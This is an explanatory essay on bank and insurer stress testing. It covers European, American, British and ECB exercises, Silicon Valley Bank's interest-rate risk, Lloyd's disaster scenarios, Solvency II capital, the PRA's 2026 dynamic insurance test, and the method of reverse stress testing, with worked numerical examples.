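European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010 and failed seven, with a combined shortfall of only €3.5bn. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later Ireland agreed to an €85bn rescue programme with the European Union and the International Monetary Fund, with up to €35bn of it set aside for banks. In March 2011 the Irish central bank published the results of a much tougher test, which used outside analysts' review of the banks' loan records and found that four banks needed another €24bn.

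The European test had applied losses on government bonds only to those that banks held for trading, although banks kept most of their holdings for the long term. It also lacked a backstop like SCAP's. Each government had to support its own banks, so a large shortfall would have fallen on governments that were already struggling to borrow. This gave supervisors a reason to prefer a low estimate of the shortfall.

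In the next European test, in July 2011, the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia had a 10.4% core capital ratio after stress, more than twice the 5% pass mark. In October the Belgian, French and Luxembourg governments broke the bank up. Dexia had financed long-term assets with short-term borrowing, and it ran short of cash as lenders pulled back and trading partners demanded more collateral. A harsher recession in the test scenario would not have exposed this weakness, because the test measured capital rather than the risk of running out of cash.

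### Silicon Valley Bank's interest-rate tests

Silicon Valley Bank's capital had been in danger for a year before the run of March 2023, because interest rates had risen and its existing bonds, which paid lower rates, had lost value. At the end of 2022 the bank reported a CET1 ratio of about 12%, but it had about $15bn of unrecognised losses on bonds that it planned to hold to maturity. Recognising them would have wiped out nearly all its capital.

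Silicon Valley Bank did test for rising rates. One standard test measures how much the value of a bank's assets minus its debts would change if rates rose by 2 percentage points. According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, the bank had breached its internal limits on this measure on and off since 2017. In April 2022 the bank changed its assumptions about how long depositors would keep their money there, which reduced the measured risk. It also removed hedges against higher rates.

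A small example shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose a bank has $100bn of bonds with a duration of five years, so their value falls by about 5% for each percentage point that rates rise. A rise of 2 points costs it $10bn. The bank also gains on its $90bn of deposits, because it goes on paying a low rate on them for as long as depositors stay. If the deposits behave like debt with a two-year duration, the gain is $3.6bn and the net loss is $6.4bn. If the analyst assumes four years, the gain is $7.2bn and the net loss is only $2.8bn, even though the bank owns the same bonds.

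No official test caught this. Because of transition periods in the rules, Silicon Valley Bank would not have entered the Federal Reserve's test until 2024. Even if it had taken part earlier, the main scenarios of 2022 and 2023 had very low interest rates, because central banks usually cut rates in a recession. Low rates raise the value of long-term bonds, so the bank's holdings of those bonds, its main weakness, would have helped it pass.

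The designers chose this. In 2014 the Bank of England tested eight British lenders against a housing slump with a sharp rise in interest rates, in which house prices fell by about 35% and unemployment reached about 12% (Bank of England, 2014). Rates still fall in the American scenarios. The rate on ten-year Treasury bonds falls by 3.3 percentage points in the main scenario for 2025 and by 1.8 in the one for 2026.

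### Results in 2025 and 2026

The European Central Bank (ECB) tested 96 banks in 2025. Finadium's *ECB stress test shows banks face €628bn losses from severe shock* reports that the banks' combined CET1 ratio falls by 4 percentage points to 12% over three years of stress. The €628bn in losses was larger than the €548bn in the 2023 test, but capital fell by less because the banks started with higher profits. The ECB cautioned that those profits might not last. In 2026 it ran a reverse stress test instead.

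Britain now stress tests its largest banks every other year. The Bank of England (2024) said it ended annual tests because banks had built up capital since the crisis and because the tests were a burden on them. In the years between, it may run less demanding exercises with its own models. In the 2025 test, the combined CET1 ratio of seven large banks fell from 14.5% to a low of about 11%, and all of them passed.

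In the 2026 United States test, all 32 banks passed, and their combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points. It fell by 1.8 points in 2025, when 22 banks were tested, and by 2.8 points in 2024, which S&P Global (2026) calls the largest fall in seven years. According to RegReport's *Fed's 2025 stress test shows banks well positioned to withstand severe recession* (2025), the Federal Reserve attributed part of the 2025 improvement to unintended volatility in its models.

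These tests are much harsher than the ones banks ran before 2008, whose losses rarely exceeded one quarter's earnings. The $708bn of losses in the 2026 American test equals almost nine quarters of the banks' stressed income. The weak point is the projected income. Projected loan losses were higher in the 2026 test than in the 2025 one, but higher projected interest income more than offset the increase. The Federal Reserve explains that its models project higher interest income under stress when recent interest income has been stronger. A few good years can therefore make banks look safer in an imagined recession, even though profits made in a boom are the most likely to disappear. The European result also depends on recent profits.

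### Whether banks should see the test in advance

Small changes in these results matter to American banks because they change how much capital the banks must hold. The further a bank's capital ratio falls in the test, the larger its "stress capital buffer", the extra capital it must hold above the minimum. For the typical bank above, one percentage point is $5bn of capital. Bank trade groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024 to get more say over the test, and the Fed promised to overhaul it the same month.

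In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models in full and to ask for comments on each year's scenarios before using them. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said the test had long suffered from too little transparency, large swings from year to year and no meaningful way to appeal, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), whose publisher was among the plaintiffs. Her complaint about swings is partly justified, because the Federal Reserve blamed its own models for part of the 2025 result, and a bank cannot plan its capital sensibly around swings that come from the models.

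Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who had worked on SCAP at the Treasury, voted against the proposal. He argued in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) that disclosure would give "illusory comfort" because officials would choose less conservative models and banks would game them.

A bank can game the test without being dishonest. Suppose the published model applies a 6% loss rate to all company loans, but in a real recession sound loans would lose 4% and risky ones 12%. The typical bank has $112.5bn of sound company loans and $37.5bn of risky ones, so its true loss would be $9bn, the same as the model's estimate. The bank then replaces $50bn of sound loans with risky ones, which pay more interest. The test still shows a $9bn loss, but the true loss would now be $13bn, and the extra interest may even improve the bank's result. If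 every large bank can see the same gap, they may all move into the same risky loans, and the official model will understate losses at all of them at once.

The Federal Reserve acknowledged this objection in a 2019 notice, which noted warnings that firms could reverse-engineer the test if the Federal Reserve disclosed too much. It replied that more detail would let the public judge whether the models were sound, which would make the test more credible. The reply is reasonable, but it does not address the shift into risky loans. Outside experts might notice that the 6% rate was too crude, but the banks that profit from the error have little reason to point it out. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* records only five comments.

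Barr has better evidence for his other worry, that a published test would become "ossified". The law required OFHEO to disclose its test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in full, including individual parameters. Frame and colleagues suggest that this made changes cumbersome and may be why the model was not updated. They do not trace the failure to gaming. The Federal Reserve's own overhaul has already caused a delay. In February 2026 the Fed kept the existing buffers in place until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on its models, which meant that the 2026 test had no effect on the capital banks must hold. Barr dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026), because the buffers would rest on outdated results.

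The Federal Reserve adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will ask for comments on scenarios and significant model changes every year. From 2028 it will also average each bank's last two results, so a bank whose ratio fell by 4 points one year and 2 the next would have a buffer based on a 3-point fall. The Federal Reserve (2026) expects the changes to halve the yearly swings without much effect on the overall level of capital. With averaging, if a bank becomes riskier, only half of the increase in its buffer will apply in the first year.

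Officials could limit the gaming by measuring banks' positions before publishing the scenario. Banks would then know how the models worked but not which shock was coming. For the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve published draft scenarios in October 2025 but started the calculation from the banks' positions at the end of December. A bank cannot remake its loan book in ten weeks, but it can sell securities or buy hedges.

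Barr has proposed a bigger change, separating capital requirements from the test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Bao, writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reported that Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, also wants supervisors to stop using the test to set capital and instead use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would then gain less from gaming the test and have a weaker case for seeing it in advance, and supervisors could try more unusual scenarios, including one in which interest rates rise. But supervisors would have to act on what they found. At Silicon Valley Bank, internal limits had indicated a problem for years before anyone forced a change.

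## How insurers set catastrophe scenarios

General insurers, which cover property, vehicles and liability, worry about a single event that damages thousands of insured items at once. An insurer of Florida homes can use past claims to predict kitchen fire claims fairly well, because a fire in one house rarely causes a fire across town. Hurricane claims may be zero for years and then exceed a decade's premiums in a day. Insurers therefore test themselves against specific events, such as a hurricane making landfall at a particular place.

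### Lloyd's Realistic Disaster Scenarios

Lloyd's of London is a market of separate insurers called syndicates. Each writes its own policies and bears its own losses, and a central fund pays claims that a failed syndicate cannot. The market lost roughly £8bn on business from 1988 to 1992 because of asbestos claims and a run of disasters. Syndicates had also sold one another large amounts of reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, so a loss that one syndicate passed on could come back to it through several others.

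In the mid-1990s Lloyd's began requiring syndicates to estimate their losses from a fixed list of disasters. According to Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios*, this is because the market must be able to withstand several catastrophes in one year. Every syndicate reports on a compulsory set of events, including two consecutive windstorms on the American Atlantic seaboard and separate windstorms in Florida, the Gulf of Mexico and Europe. They also report on alternative scenarios closer to their own business.

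Lloyd's specifies where a storm makes landfall and the insured loss across the whole industry, so that different syndicates calculate the same thing. In one version, according to Insurance Insider ILS's *Lloyd's RDS*, a windstorm in Miami-Dade County causes $131bn of insured losses. Another Florida storm hits the county next to Tampa, on the opposite coast. As Hurricane Irma approached the state in 2017, Insurance Insider's *Lloyd's may have greater exposure to new Irma track* used these scenarios to show that Lloyd's had more to lose on the Tampa side. A scenario that specified only "a Florida hurricane" would not have shown this difference.

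Each syndicate works out which of its policies lie in the storm's path and what it would pay on them. Suppose a syndicate insures 100 hotels on the Atlantic coast, and a storm does $2m of damage to each. The owners bear the first $0.4m of each loss, so the syndicate pays $1.6m per hotel, a gross loss of $160m. It has bought reinsurance that pays up to $120m once a storm has cost it $40m, so its net loss is $40m. A second storm further up the coast then costs it $140m gross.

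Lloyd's reporting rules for 2026 cap a syndicate's gross loss in a scenario at 80% of the sum of its required capital and forecast profit, and its final net loss at 30% of that sum. If the sum is $400m, the limits are $320m and $120m.

| $m | First storm | Second storm | Both storms | Share of $400m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross loss | 160 | 140 | 300 | 75% |
| Net loss if the reinsurance covers each storm | 40 | 40 | 80 | 20% |
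| Net loss if the first storm uses it up | 40 | 140 | 180 | 45% |

The syndicate meets the gross limit, but it meets the net limit only if its reinsurance cover resets after the first storm. A test with one storm would not have revealed this. The gross limit matters too, because a reinsurer may pay late, dispute the claim or fail.

Lloyd's then totals the syndicates' losses from each compulsory event. Adding up gross losses can count the same damage twice. If one syndicate owes $100m and has reinsured $60m of it with another, their gross losses sum to $160m, although policyholders receive only $100m. Net losses sum to the right figure, provided every reinsurer pays.

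A fixed list is weak because syndicates know what is on it. A syndicate could meet every limit by insuring property just outside the paths of the listed storms, much as a bank could move into risky loans that a published model rates as safe. The alternative scenarios help only if the syndicate chooses them honestly.

### What "1 in 200" means

A list of disasters is little help in working out how much capital an insurer needs in total, because the events have no probabilities attached. European regulators set that amount with Solvency II, in force since 2016, and Britain has its own version, Solvency UK. Hymans Robertson's *Under Pressure* (2025) describes the British standard as enough capital for a 1-in-200 stress over one year. Let L be the amount by which the insurer's assets minus its liabilities fall over the next year. The requirement is the smallest amount x for which the probability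 that L exceeds x is no more than 0.5%.

No insurer has 200 years of useful records, so modellers use simulations. They build a catalogue of thousands of artificial storms and earthquakes that fit the physics and the historical record, and give each an annual frequency. A computer then draws, say, 10,000 possible versions of next year and calculates the insurer's loss in each. The 50 worst years make up 0.5% of the total, so the 50th-largest loss sets the requirement.

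The size of losses beyond the 1-in-200-year level does not affect the capital requirement, so an insurer whose worst simulated year costs $450m can have the same requirement as one whose worst year costs $4bn. An insurer that holds exactly the required capital each year has about a 5% chance of a loss larger than its capital at some point in ten years.

An insurer's total loss, L, includes falls in the value of investments and other losses as well as catastrophes. Solvency II's standard formula works out the capital needed for each risk and then combines the amounts, allowing for the chance that the risks will not all go wrong together. For two risks that need capital A and B, with correlation ρ, the total is √(A² + B² + 2ρAB). If an insurer needs $400m for its investments and $300m for its insurance business, and ρ is 0.25, the formula gives $557m. If both losses happened in full in the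 same year, the insurer would lose $700m, which is $143m more. A scenario in which markets crash during a bad hurricane season exposes this gap, and the insurer can then decide whether the correlation of 0.25 is believable.

Regulators expect each insurer to assess its particular risks in an own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA), whereas a standard formula suits an average firm. The Bank of England expects the ORSA to include reverse stress tests. In one, an insurer might look for the combination of storms and unpaid reinsurance that would use up its capital.

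### Britain's live exercise in 2026

Insurers normally calculate a scenario's losses knowing the storm's path and the damage it caused. In a real disaster, they have to start before anyone knows either. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, designed its Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test with this problem in mind. The Bank of England's *General insurance stress test 2025* described a single scenario containing several events, with results only for the industry as a whole. The test was later delayed by a year.

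The live phase began on 5 May 2026. *Final inject completes the PRA DyGIST exercise* (Lister, 2026) describes how the PRA released news of five events in six instalments over the next three weeks. Lister works for Moody's, which sells catastrophe models to insurers. Her earlier *PRA DyGIST stress test update* shows how the crisis unfolded. In the first instalment, an earthquake and tsunami struck the Pacific Northwest. Hurricane Taurus was still at sea, and details of the damage came on 7 May. Forecasters issued red warnings for a British windstorm over the following weekend, and insurers learned of its damage on 12 May. A global market downturn and a cyberattack on manufacturers happened at the same time, and news of the cyberattack was still arriving on 21 May. Firms had until 31 July to submit their final figures.

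Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026) reports stress test results that the PRA published on 23 November. The 25 insurers that took part, including the Lloyd's market, account for more than 80% of British general insurance. No insurer fell below its capital requirement. The market downturn did the most damage, cutting the industry's capital from 183% of the requirement to 158%. It hurt insurers more than the hurricane did because reinsurance absorbed about 72% of gross losses on the insured events.

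Insurers kept $28 of every $100 of gross loss and expected to recover the other $72 from reinsurers, so the industry's result depends on reinsurers paying. If reinsurers paid only three-quarters of what they owed, the insurers' share would rise to $46, an increase of almost two-thirds. The PRA was somewhat reassured that no single reinsurer carried more than 10% of the industry's gross losses from any one event. The position of individual firms was less reassuring, because some shared reinsurance with other companies in the same group and it was unclear how much each would get if several claimed together.

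Insurers' mitigating actions had the same problem. Before these actions, the combined scenario would have pushed most participants past their internal risk limits. Their recovery plans included money from parent companies, but some parents had no contractual duty to provide it, and the exercise did not test whether they could afford to. An insurer can make a scenario look mild by counting on help that others may need at the same time, much as banks before 2008 assumed they could sell assets in a crisis.

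The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents firms in the Lloyd's market, described the exercise as a "fire drill" rather than a check on models. This is probably right, because Moody's gave its clients ten simulated storms chosen to match the reported losses from Hurricane Taurus. Insurers who followed its guidance would tend to agree with one another, and an error in Moody's catalogue would affect them all. KPMG's *PRA Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test* (2026) notes that in a real crisis firms would also have market data and would have to consider the effects on customers.

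In *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test*, Seers and Tinson (2026) reported in September that the industry wanted the PRA to rethink its dynamic stress test, partly because of the heavy reporting demands. The PRA has no plans to run another before 2029, though it expects insurers to consider similar exercises in their own assessments. Three years is a long gap, since many of the people who learned from this test will have changed jobs.

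### Cyberattacks and other events without loss records

Storm modellers have a long record of storms, but nobody has a comparable record of cyberattacks that disable thousands of companies at once, and the software and the attackers change every year. In the 2026 exercise, insurers' estimates of the cyber losses varied considerably. Insurers relied on underwriters' judgement, and several lacked enough detail about the technology and suppliers their customers depended on. The cyberattack scenario produced fairly small gross losses, but its net losses were in the same range as those from the natural catastrophes, which suggests that insurers had less reinsurance against it.

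Infosecurity Magazine's *Regulator Stress Test Highlights Cyber Insurance Concerns* reports that in an earlier PRA test, 17 general insurers and 21 Lloyd's syndicates estimated their losses from a cloud outage, a data theft and a widespread ransomware attack. Their estimates of how likely these events were varied widely, especially for the cloud outage and the data theft.

Under a 1-in-200 standard, an insurer's capital requirement can depend heavily on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Suppose two insurers agree that a cloud outage would cost each of them $500m. If one thinks it will happen once in 50 years, the outage alone raises its capital requirement to at least $500m, leaving aside any profit elsewhere. If the other thinks it will happen once in 500 years, the outage falls beyond the 1-in-200 threshold and may add little to its requirement. The main advantage of a scenario here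 is that both insurers can compare the $500m loss with their capital and judge whether they could survive, without estimating a probability.

Insurers also disagreed about what their policies covered. The PRA asked what would happen if important exclusions, such as those for acts of war, failed. After the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, which Western governments blamed on Russia, insurers and customers went to court over whether such exclusions applied. Even with a good model of the attack, an insurer cannot be sure what it has promised to pay until a court rules on the policy's wording.

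Lloyd's has added cyber events to its disaster scenarios. CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk, designed scenarios of a power outage, a malware attack and a cloud outage for syndicates to use. Lloyd's also estimates how much wider shocks would damage the world economy. Its scenario of extreme weather disrupting food and water supplies would cost $5 trillion over five years, according to Insurance Journal (2023). That figure is a weighted average of three severities, which range from $3 trillion to $17.6 trillion, and it depends heavily on the weights. Even if the middle case cost no more than the mildest, the extreme case could have a weight of at most 14%. With a weight of 30%, the average would be at least $7.4 trillion.

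Losses caused by AI could resemble the cloud outage. If 2,000 companies used the same AI model to advise customers, an update could make it give the same wrong advice everywhere. If each company had $1m of liability cover from the same insurer and claimed all of it, the insurer would owe $2bn. The insurer might have recorded these as 2,000 small, unrelated policies. A useful scenario would start with a list of which customers depend on which model, the kind of information insurers struggled to get for cyber risk. Insurers would also need to check older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, as they have had to do for cyber.

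### Scenarios that missed

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers had failed to anticipate how losses from a single event could combine. American insurers normally included terrorism in commercial policies and did not charge separately for it, so they had little reason to estimate what it might cost. The attacks produced claims for buildings, aircraft, lost business, injured workers and deaths, which different departments had insured as separate risks. An insurer that had tested a large fire and an air crash separately would have underestimated the combined loss.

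Whether a catastrophe counts as one event can be a legal question. After the September 11 attacks, the World Trade Center's leaseholder, which had insurance of about $3.5bn per occurrence, argued that the two aircraft made two occurrences. Juries decided differently for different insurers, depending on the policy wording. Reinsurers largely stopped covering terrorism after the attacks, and in 2002 Congress agreed that the federal government would share future terrorism losses.

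Lloyd's has had to revise its figures even for storms, the best-recorded catastrophes. Insurance Post's *Lloyd's raises upper disaster limit* reports that Lloyd's increased its scenarios for Florida, the Gulf of Mexico and the wider United States for the start of 2006. The likely reason is Hurricane Katrina, which had flooded New Orleans the previous August. If so, the list already contained the right kind of event and only the size was wrong, which is much easier to fix than a missing event.

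### What insurers can do that banks cannot

Catastrophe insurers have some advantages over banks. Depositors' fears can cause a bank run, but fear does not make a hurricane stronger. A general insurer's customers can claim only after a loss, so they cannot all demand their money because of a rumour. Insurers can also reduce their risk by covering unrelated events, such as earthquakes in Japan and windstorms in Europe, whereas a global recession can hurt a bank's loans everywhere.

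Insurers can also limit their losses by contract. A policy has a maximum payment, and most last a year, after which the insurer can raise the price, exclude a risk or stop offering cover. A bank cannot do this with a 25-year mortgage. Even a disaster that nobody understands can have a known maximum cost for an insurer, as long as courts uphold the policy's wording.

A policy limit caps the insurer's loss but not the harm an accident does. Suppose a chemical company has $100m of liability insurance and an accident at its plant does $1bn of harm to the town around it. The insurer pays $100m. It would pay the same if the accident did $100bn of harm, so its stress test gives the same result for both accidents.

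## Running a reverse stress test, with the euro area exercise of 2026

The Federal Reserve specifies the recession in its stress test and Lloyd's specifies the storms in its own, so a firm can pass either test without working out what would cause its own failure. In December 2008, three months after Lehman Brothers failed, Britain's Financial Services Authority proposed requiring firms to work this out, and it adopted the rule in December 2009. The two regulators that replaced it in 2013, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, kept the requirement.

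Under the rule, a firm must find a range of circumstances that would make its business plan unviable and assess how likely they are. If the risk of failure is unacceptably high, the firm must act to prevent or reduce it. The firm still has to judge likelihood, but only for events that it already knows would destroy it, whereas a likelihood grid ranks "rare" events low before anyone has looked closely at them. The rule's weakness is that the firm decides what is unacceptable by its own appetite for risk, so a reckless firm can accept a high risk of failure.

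### Failing before the money runs out

Under the regulators' guidance, a business plan has failed when the market loses confidence in the firm and the firm can no longer carry on its business. For example, its trading partners might refuse to deal with it, or its shareholders might refuse to put in more money. This can happen while the firm still reports plenty of capital, as Silicon Valley Bank did.

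The typical bank from the earlier examples has $60bn of CET1 capital and $500bn of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12%. Suppose it borrows heavily from funds that may lend only to highly rated banks, and its managers expect a rating agency to downgrade it if the ratio reaches 9%. A net loss of $15bn would then be enough to make the bank fail, because the downgrade would cut off that funding. Reaching the 4.5% regulatory minimum would take a net loss of $37.5bn, two and a half times as much.

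Nobody can calculate the point at which lenders lose confidence. They compare banks with one another, so 9% may look safe when rivals have 8% and alarming when they have 14%. The managers have to choose a level, and it helps to ask the people who would leave, such as the largest depositors and the funds, what would make them do so.

### Working back from the endpoint

The analyst starts by fixing the endpoint. It can be a level of capital, a shortage of cash or another kind of failure, such as losing a licence. For some firms it should be a harm outside the firm, such as a given number of deaths. The usual mistake is to pick a level that would embarrass the firm without threatening it, so that the test finds the causes of a bad year rather than of failure.

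The next step is to list the routes to the endpoint. The typical bank could lose $15bn through bad loans, a collapse in income or a trading disaster. A run that forced it to sell $150bn of loans at a 10% discount would cost the same amount within days, before any income could offset it. A cyberattack that locked customers out of their accounts for a week might start such a run even if every borrower was paying on time. The main choice is whom to ask, since credit staff know the loans, the treasurer knows which lenders are nervous and the head of IT knows which systems have no backup. Firms tend to go wrong by starting from the risks they already monitor and stopping at the first one that is large enough. A firm with a statistical model of its losses can also have a computer search for the most likely combination of shocks that would reach the endpoint, although the search covers only the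 shocks in the model.

The analyst then turns each route into a dated story with consistent numbers. For example, a war closes a major shipping lane and gas prices double for a year. Chemical makers, fertiliser plants and haulage firms default first. They lay off workers, who fall behind on credit cards and later on mortgages. The analyst has to decide how far to follow this chain, because each step adds realism but requires another guess. The common mistake is a contradiction that makes the bank look stronger, such as a deep recession in which its lending keeps growing.

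Sizing the shocks is mostly trial and error. The consultancy Zanders advises banks to adjust the severity until the loss reaches the target. It warns that finding a balanced set of shocks takes expert judgement, which the bank should document. Suppose $40bn of the typical bank's $150bn of company loans went to firms that use a lot of energy. The analyst's first attempt lowers the ratio only to 11.4%, so the shocks must be larger.

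| $bn | First attempt | All shocks raised | Only energy losses raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-intensive firms ($40bn) | 8% = 3.2 | 16% = 6.4 | 38% = 15.2 |
| Other companies ($110bn) | 2% = 2.2 | 4% = 4.4 | 2% = 2.2 |
| Mortgages ($200bn) | 1% = 2.0 | 2% = 4.0 | 1% = 2.0 |
| Credit cards ($50bn) | 8% = 4.0 | 11% = 5.5 | 8% = 4.0 |
| Trading | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Income before losses | 9.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
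| Net loss | 3.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| CET1 ratio at the end | 11.4% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

Both of the larger versions reach 9%, but only one is believable. If the bank recovers half of each defaulted loan, a 38% loss rate means 76% of its energy-intensive borrowers default while other companies hardly suffer. An analyst who adjusts whichever number is easiest to change will often end up with something like this, and managers will dismiss the whole scenario as far-fetched.

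The scenario also shows which warning signs would appear early. Gas prices and the cost of insuring tankers would rise months before any borrower defaulted, followed by late payments from chemical firms. A good warning sign has to leave enough time to act, but earlier signs give more false alarms. The bank's own capital ratio is a poor choice because it changes last. Failing to act on a warning sign is more damaging than choosing a poor one, as with Silicon Valley Bank's repeated breaches of its interest-rate limit.

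Finally, the managers decide what to change. They can alter the business now, for instance by lending less to energy-intensive firms, or prepare mitigating actions to use if the scenario begins to happen. A bank's recovery plan also covers such actions. Changing the business reduces profit every year, so managers are tempted to rely on planned actions instead, but these often depend on other people having money to spend in a crisis.

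### Why the ECB chose 300 basis points

In 2026 the ECB required the 110 banks it supervises directly to run a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk. According to the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), each bank had to write its own scenario in which wars, sanctions or similar events cut its CET1 ratio by at least 300 basis points. About a fifth of the banks chose a larger fall. The exercise replaced a reverse stress test that the banks would otherwise have had to run in their yearly assessment of their own capital needs.

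The ECB based the figure on past crises. It looked at national banking sectors in the European Union that had lost capital in a given year over the last 15 to 20 years, a period that includes the global financial crisis and the euro area debt crisis. The median loss was around 225 to 250 basis points, and the ECB rounded up to what it called a conservative but not excessively severe figure.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The column *How do you break a bank?* (van Wiggen, 2026) points out that the calculation of capital ratios has changed a great deal over the same period, so a fall of 250 basis points in 2008 does not measure the same thing as one today. The median also describes whole banking sectors in single years, but a crisis can last longer than a year, and the banks that fail lose proportionally far more than their sector does.

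For most banks the target was also well short of failure. The banks' combined CET1 ratio was about 16% at the start of the ECB's 2025 test, so a 3-point loss would leave 13%. Becker (2026), in *EZB*, reported for Reuters that the ECB's combined CET1 requirements and guidance for 2027 average 11.3% of risk-weighted assets. An average bank that suffered its own worst geopolitical scenario would therefore still have more capital than supervisors ask for. Some banks might lose their lenders' confidence at 13%, but the ECB did not ask banks to find the level at which that would happen, so the exercise was closer to a search for a severe scenario than to a test of what would make a bank fail.

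The ECB warns against comparing the 300 basis points with the falls in its ordinary tests. In those tests, banks must assume that their balance sheets stay the same size, and the rules cap or floor some projections, which makes the results harsher. In the reverse test, banks used their own models. A fall of 3 percentage points in a bank's own model might require a more severe recession than a fall of 4 points under the ordinary rules.

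Banks could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would provide help beyond what had already been approved, because the ECB thought prudent managers should not count on a rescue. This restriction addresses the explanation Haldane heard for the mild tests before 2008, that nobody bothers to test a shock severe enough to bring in the government.

The ECB also had banks trace their losses through three channels. In the financial market channel, frightened investors sell assets and charge more to lend. The real economy channel covers disrupted trade, higher commodity prices and uncertainty, which hurt the bank's borrowers. The safety and security channel covers physical damage, armed conflict and cyberattacks. Most banks expected the most harm to come through the real economy channel. The closing of a strait could cause losses through all three at once,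 so a bank can use the channels to check whether it has left something out of its scenario.

The ECB lost part of the benefit of a reverse test by specifying geopolitics as the cause. A bank whose most likely cause of failure was an ordinary property slump had to look for a war or a sanctions regime that would produce one.

### What the banks sent in

Each bank could name up to five triggers. The most common were military conflict, disrupted supply chains, sanctions, loss of economic confidence, political instability and cyberattacks. Most of the losses came from loans going bad or from lower interest income, depending on whether the bank had assumed rising or falling interest rates. The ECB concluded that most banks understood how such events would affect them.

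The ECB compared each bank's assumptions about growth, unemployment and property prices with the historical record, and found that some banks needed far larger shocks than others to lose 300 basis points. A bank might need a large shock because it is safe or because its model barely responds to worse economic conditions, and the latter would concern the ECB.

Suppose two banks the size of the typical bank each reach a $15bn loss, one with a 4-point rise in unemployment and the other with a 10-point rise. The first bank's model projects $3.75bn of losses for each point, and the second bank's projects only $1.5bn. In the American scenario for 2026, unemployment rises by 5.5 points, so the second bank would expect to lose about $8bn. If its loans are as risky as the first bank's, it would lose nearly $21bn. Its managers could check the model against what the bank lost for each point of unemployment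 in past recessions. Making every bank reach the same loss exposes this kind of error well, because a model that responds too weakly to unemployment needs an implausibly severe scenario to get there, while in an ordinary test it would project reassuringly small losses.

Some banks' scenarios were inconsistent. In a few cases the losses had no clear connection to the parts of the business most exposed to geopolitics, or loan losses fell when they should have risen. Some banks assumed they would keep growing during the crisis. Growth supports a bank's income, and in a reverse test it also makes the target easier to reach. If the typical bank's risk-weighted assets grew by 5%, its ratio would fall from 12% to 11.4% before it had lost any money, which is almost a fifth of the 300 basis point target.

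The weakest part was the link between capital and cash. Banks reported their liquidity coverage ratio, which compares the assets they could quickly turn into cash with the cash they would expect to lose over 30 days of stress. In the banks' own scenarios, the median ratio fell only from 186% to 163% over a year, well above the required 100%. Several banks projected no meaningful strain on their cash after losing 3 points of capital, although depositors and lenders usually withdraw some of their money after such a loss. Some banks also projected little or no change in their foreign currency liquidity, but a European bank that borrows dollars for short periods can run out of them while it still has plenty of euros.

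This finding matters more than the others because the British definition of failure depends on a loss of confidence. A bank that calculates its capital losses carefully but assumes that nobody will withdraw money has left out the stage at which it would fail.

The ECB also asked what else might go wrong, and 86 of the 110 banks named cyberattacks, with 57 ranking them as the main disruption. The ECB did not count such operational risks towards the 300 basis points, but several banks included attacks on power networks or other infrastructure and counted the resulting loan losses. The other banks gave no figure for cyberattacks, the disruption mentioned most often.

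The results will not change the ECB's guidance to each bank on how much extra capital to hold. Serious weaknesses in a bank's methods could still affect its binding requirement, through the ECB's yearly assessment of how well the bank is run. This arrangement is close to what Barr has proposed for the American test. It gives banks little to gain from making their scenarios look mild, but it also leaves supervisors with less leverage over a bank that does the work badly. The ECB (2026) said it would follow up with such banks.

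### When every bank has the same plan

Each bank also had to list the mitigating actions it would take. The actions that banks quantified offset a material share of the lost capital. The ECB sorted the actions by how much they depend on conditions outside the bank.

| Action | Share of banks | Depends on outside conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Recover IT systems after a cyberattack | 74% | Largely not |
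| Closer monitoring and early warning | 60% | Largely not |
| Cut costs | 44% | Largely not |
| Suspend or cut dividends | 59% | Partly |
| Reduce or stop new business | 50% | Partly |
| Tighten lending standards | 47% | Partly |
| Sell loan portfolios or other assets | 40% | Yes |
| Change interest rates on loans and deposits | 39% | Yes |
| Issue shares or obtain new capital | 22% | Yes |

The two most popular actions would do little to restore capital. Many of the others would work for one bank in trouble but much less well if dozens of banks tried them at once. If 40% of the 110 banks tried to sell loans, there would be 44 sellers, and the usual buyers include other banks.

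Suppose the typical bank has reached a capital ratio of 9%, with $45bn of capital against $500bn of risk-weighted assets, and sells $20bn of company loans, which reduces its risk-weighted assets by the same amount. At 97 cents on the dollar, the bank loses $0.6bn and its ratio rises to 9.25%. At 85 cents, it loses $3bn and the ratio falls to 8.75%. The sale raises the ratio only if the price is above 91 cents, so a bank that writes "sell loans" in its plan without a price has not shown that the action would raise its ratio.

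Stopping new lending saves capital at the bank that does it, but if half the banks in the euro area do the same, companies that would have survived cannot refinance their debts, and every bank's loan losses rise. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, warned in November that banks might be unable to raise capital in a crisis if many of them tried to adjust in the same way, according to Europa Press' *El BCE alerta de que el golpe geopolítico tardará en aflorar* (2026). A supervisor can collect all the banks' plans and count how many rely on the same response, which no single bank could learn from its own figures.

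### New Zealand's lower endpoint

In the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's 2024 exercise, which Adams-Kane described, banks looked for events that would take them below their regulatory minimums. The typical bank, with a minimum of 4.5%, would need a net loss of more than $37.5bn to fall below it, compared with $15bn to reach the ECB's target.

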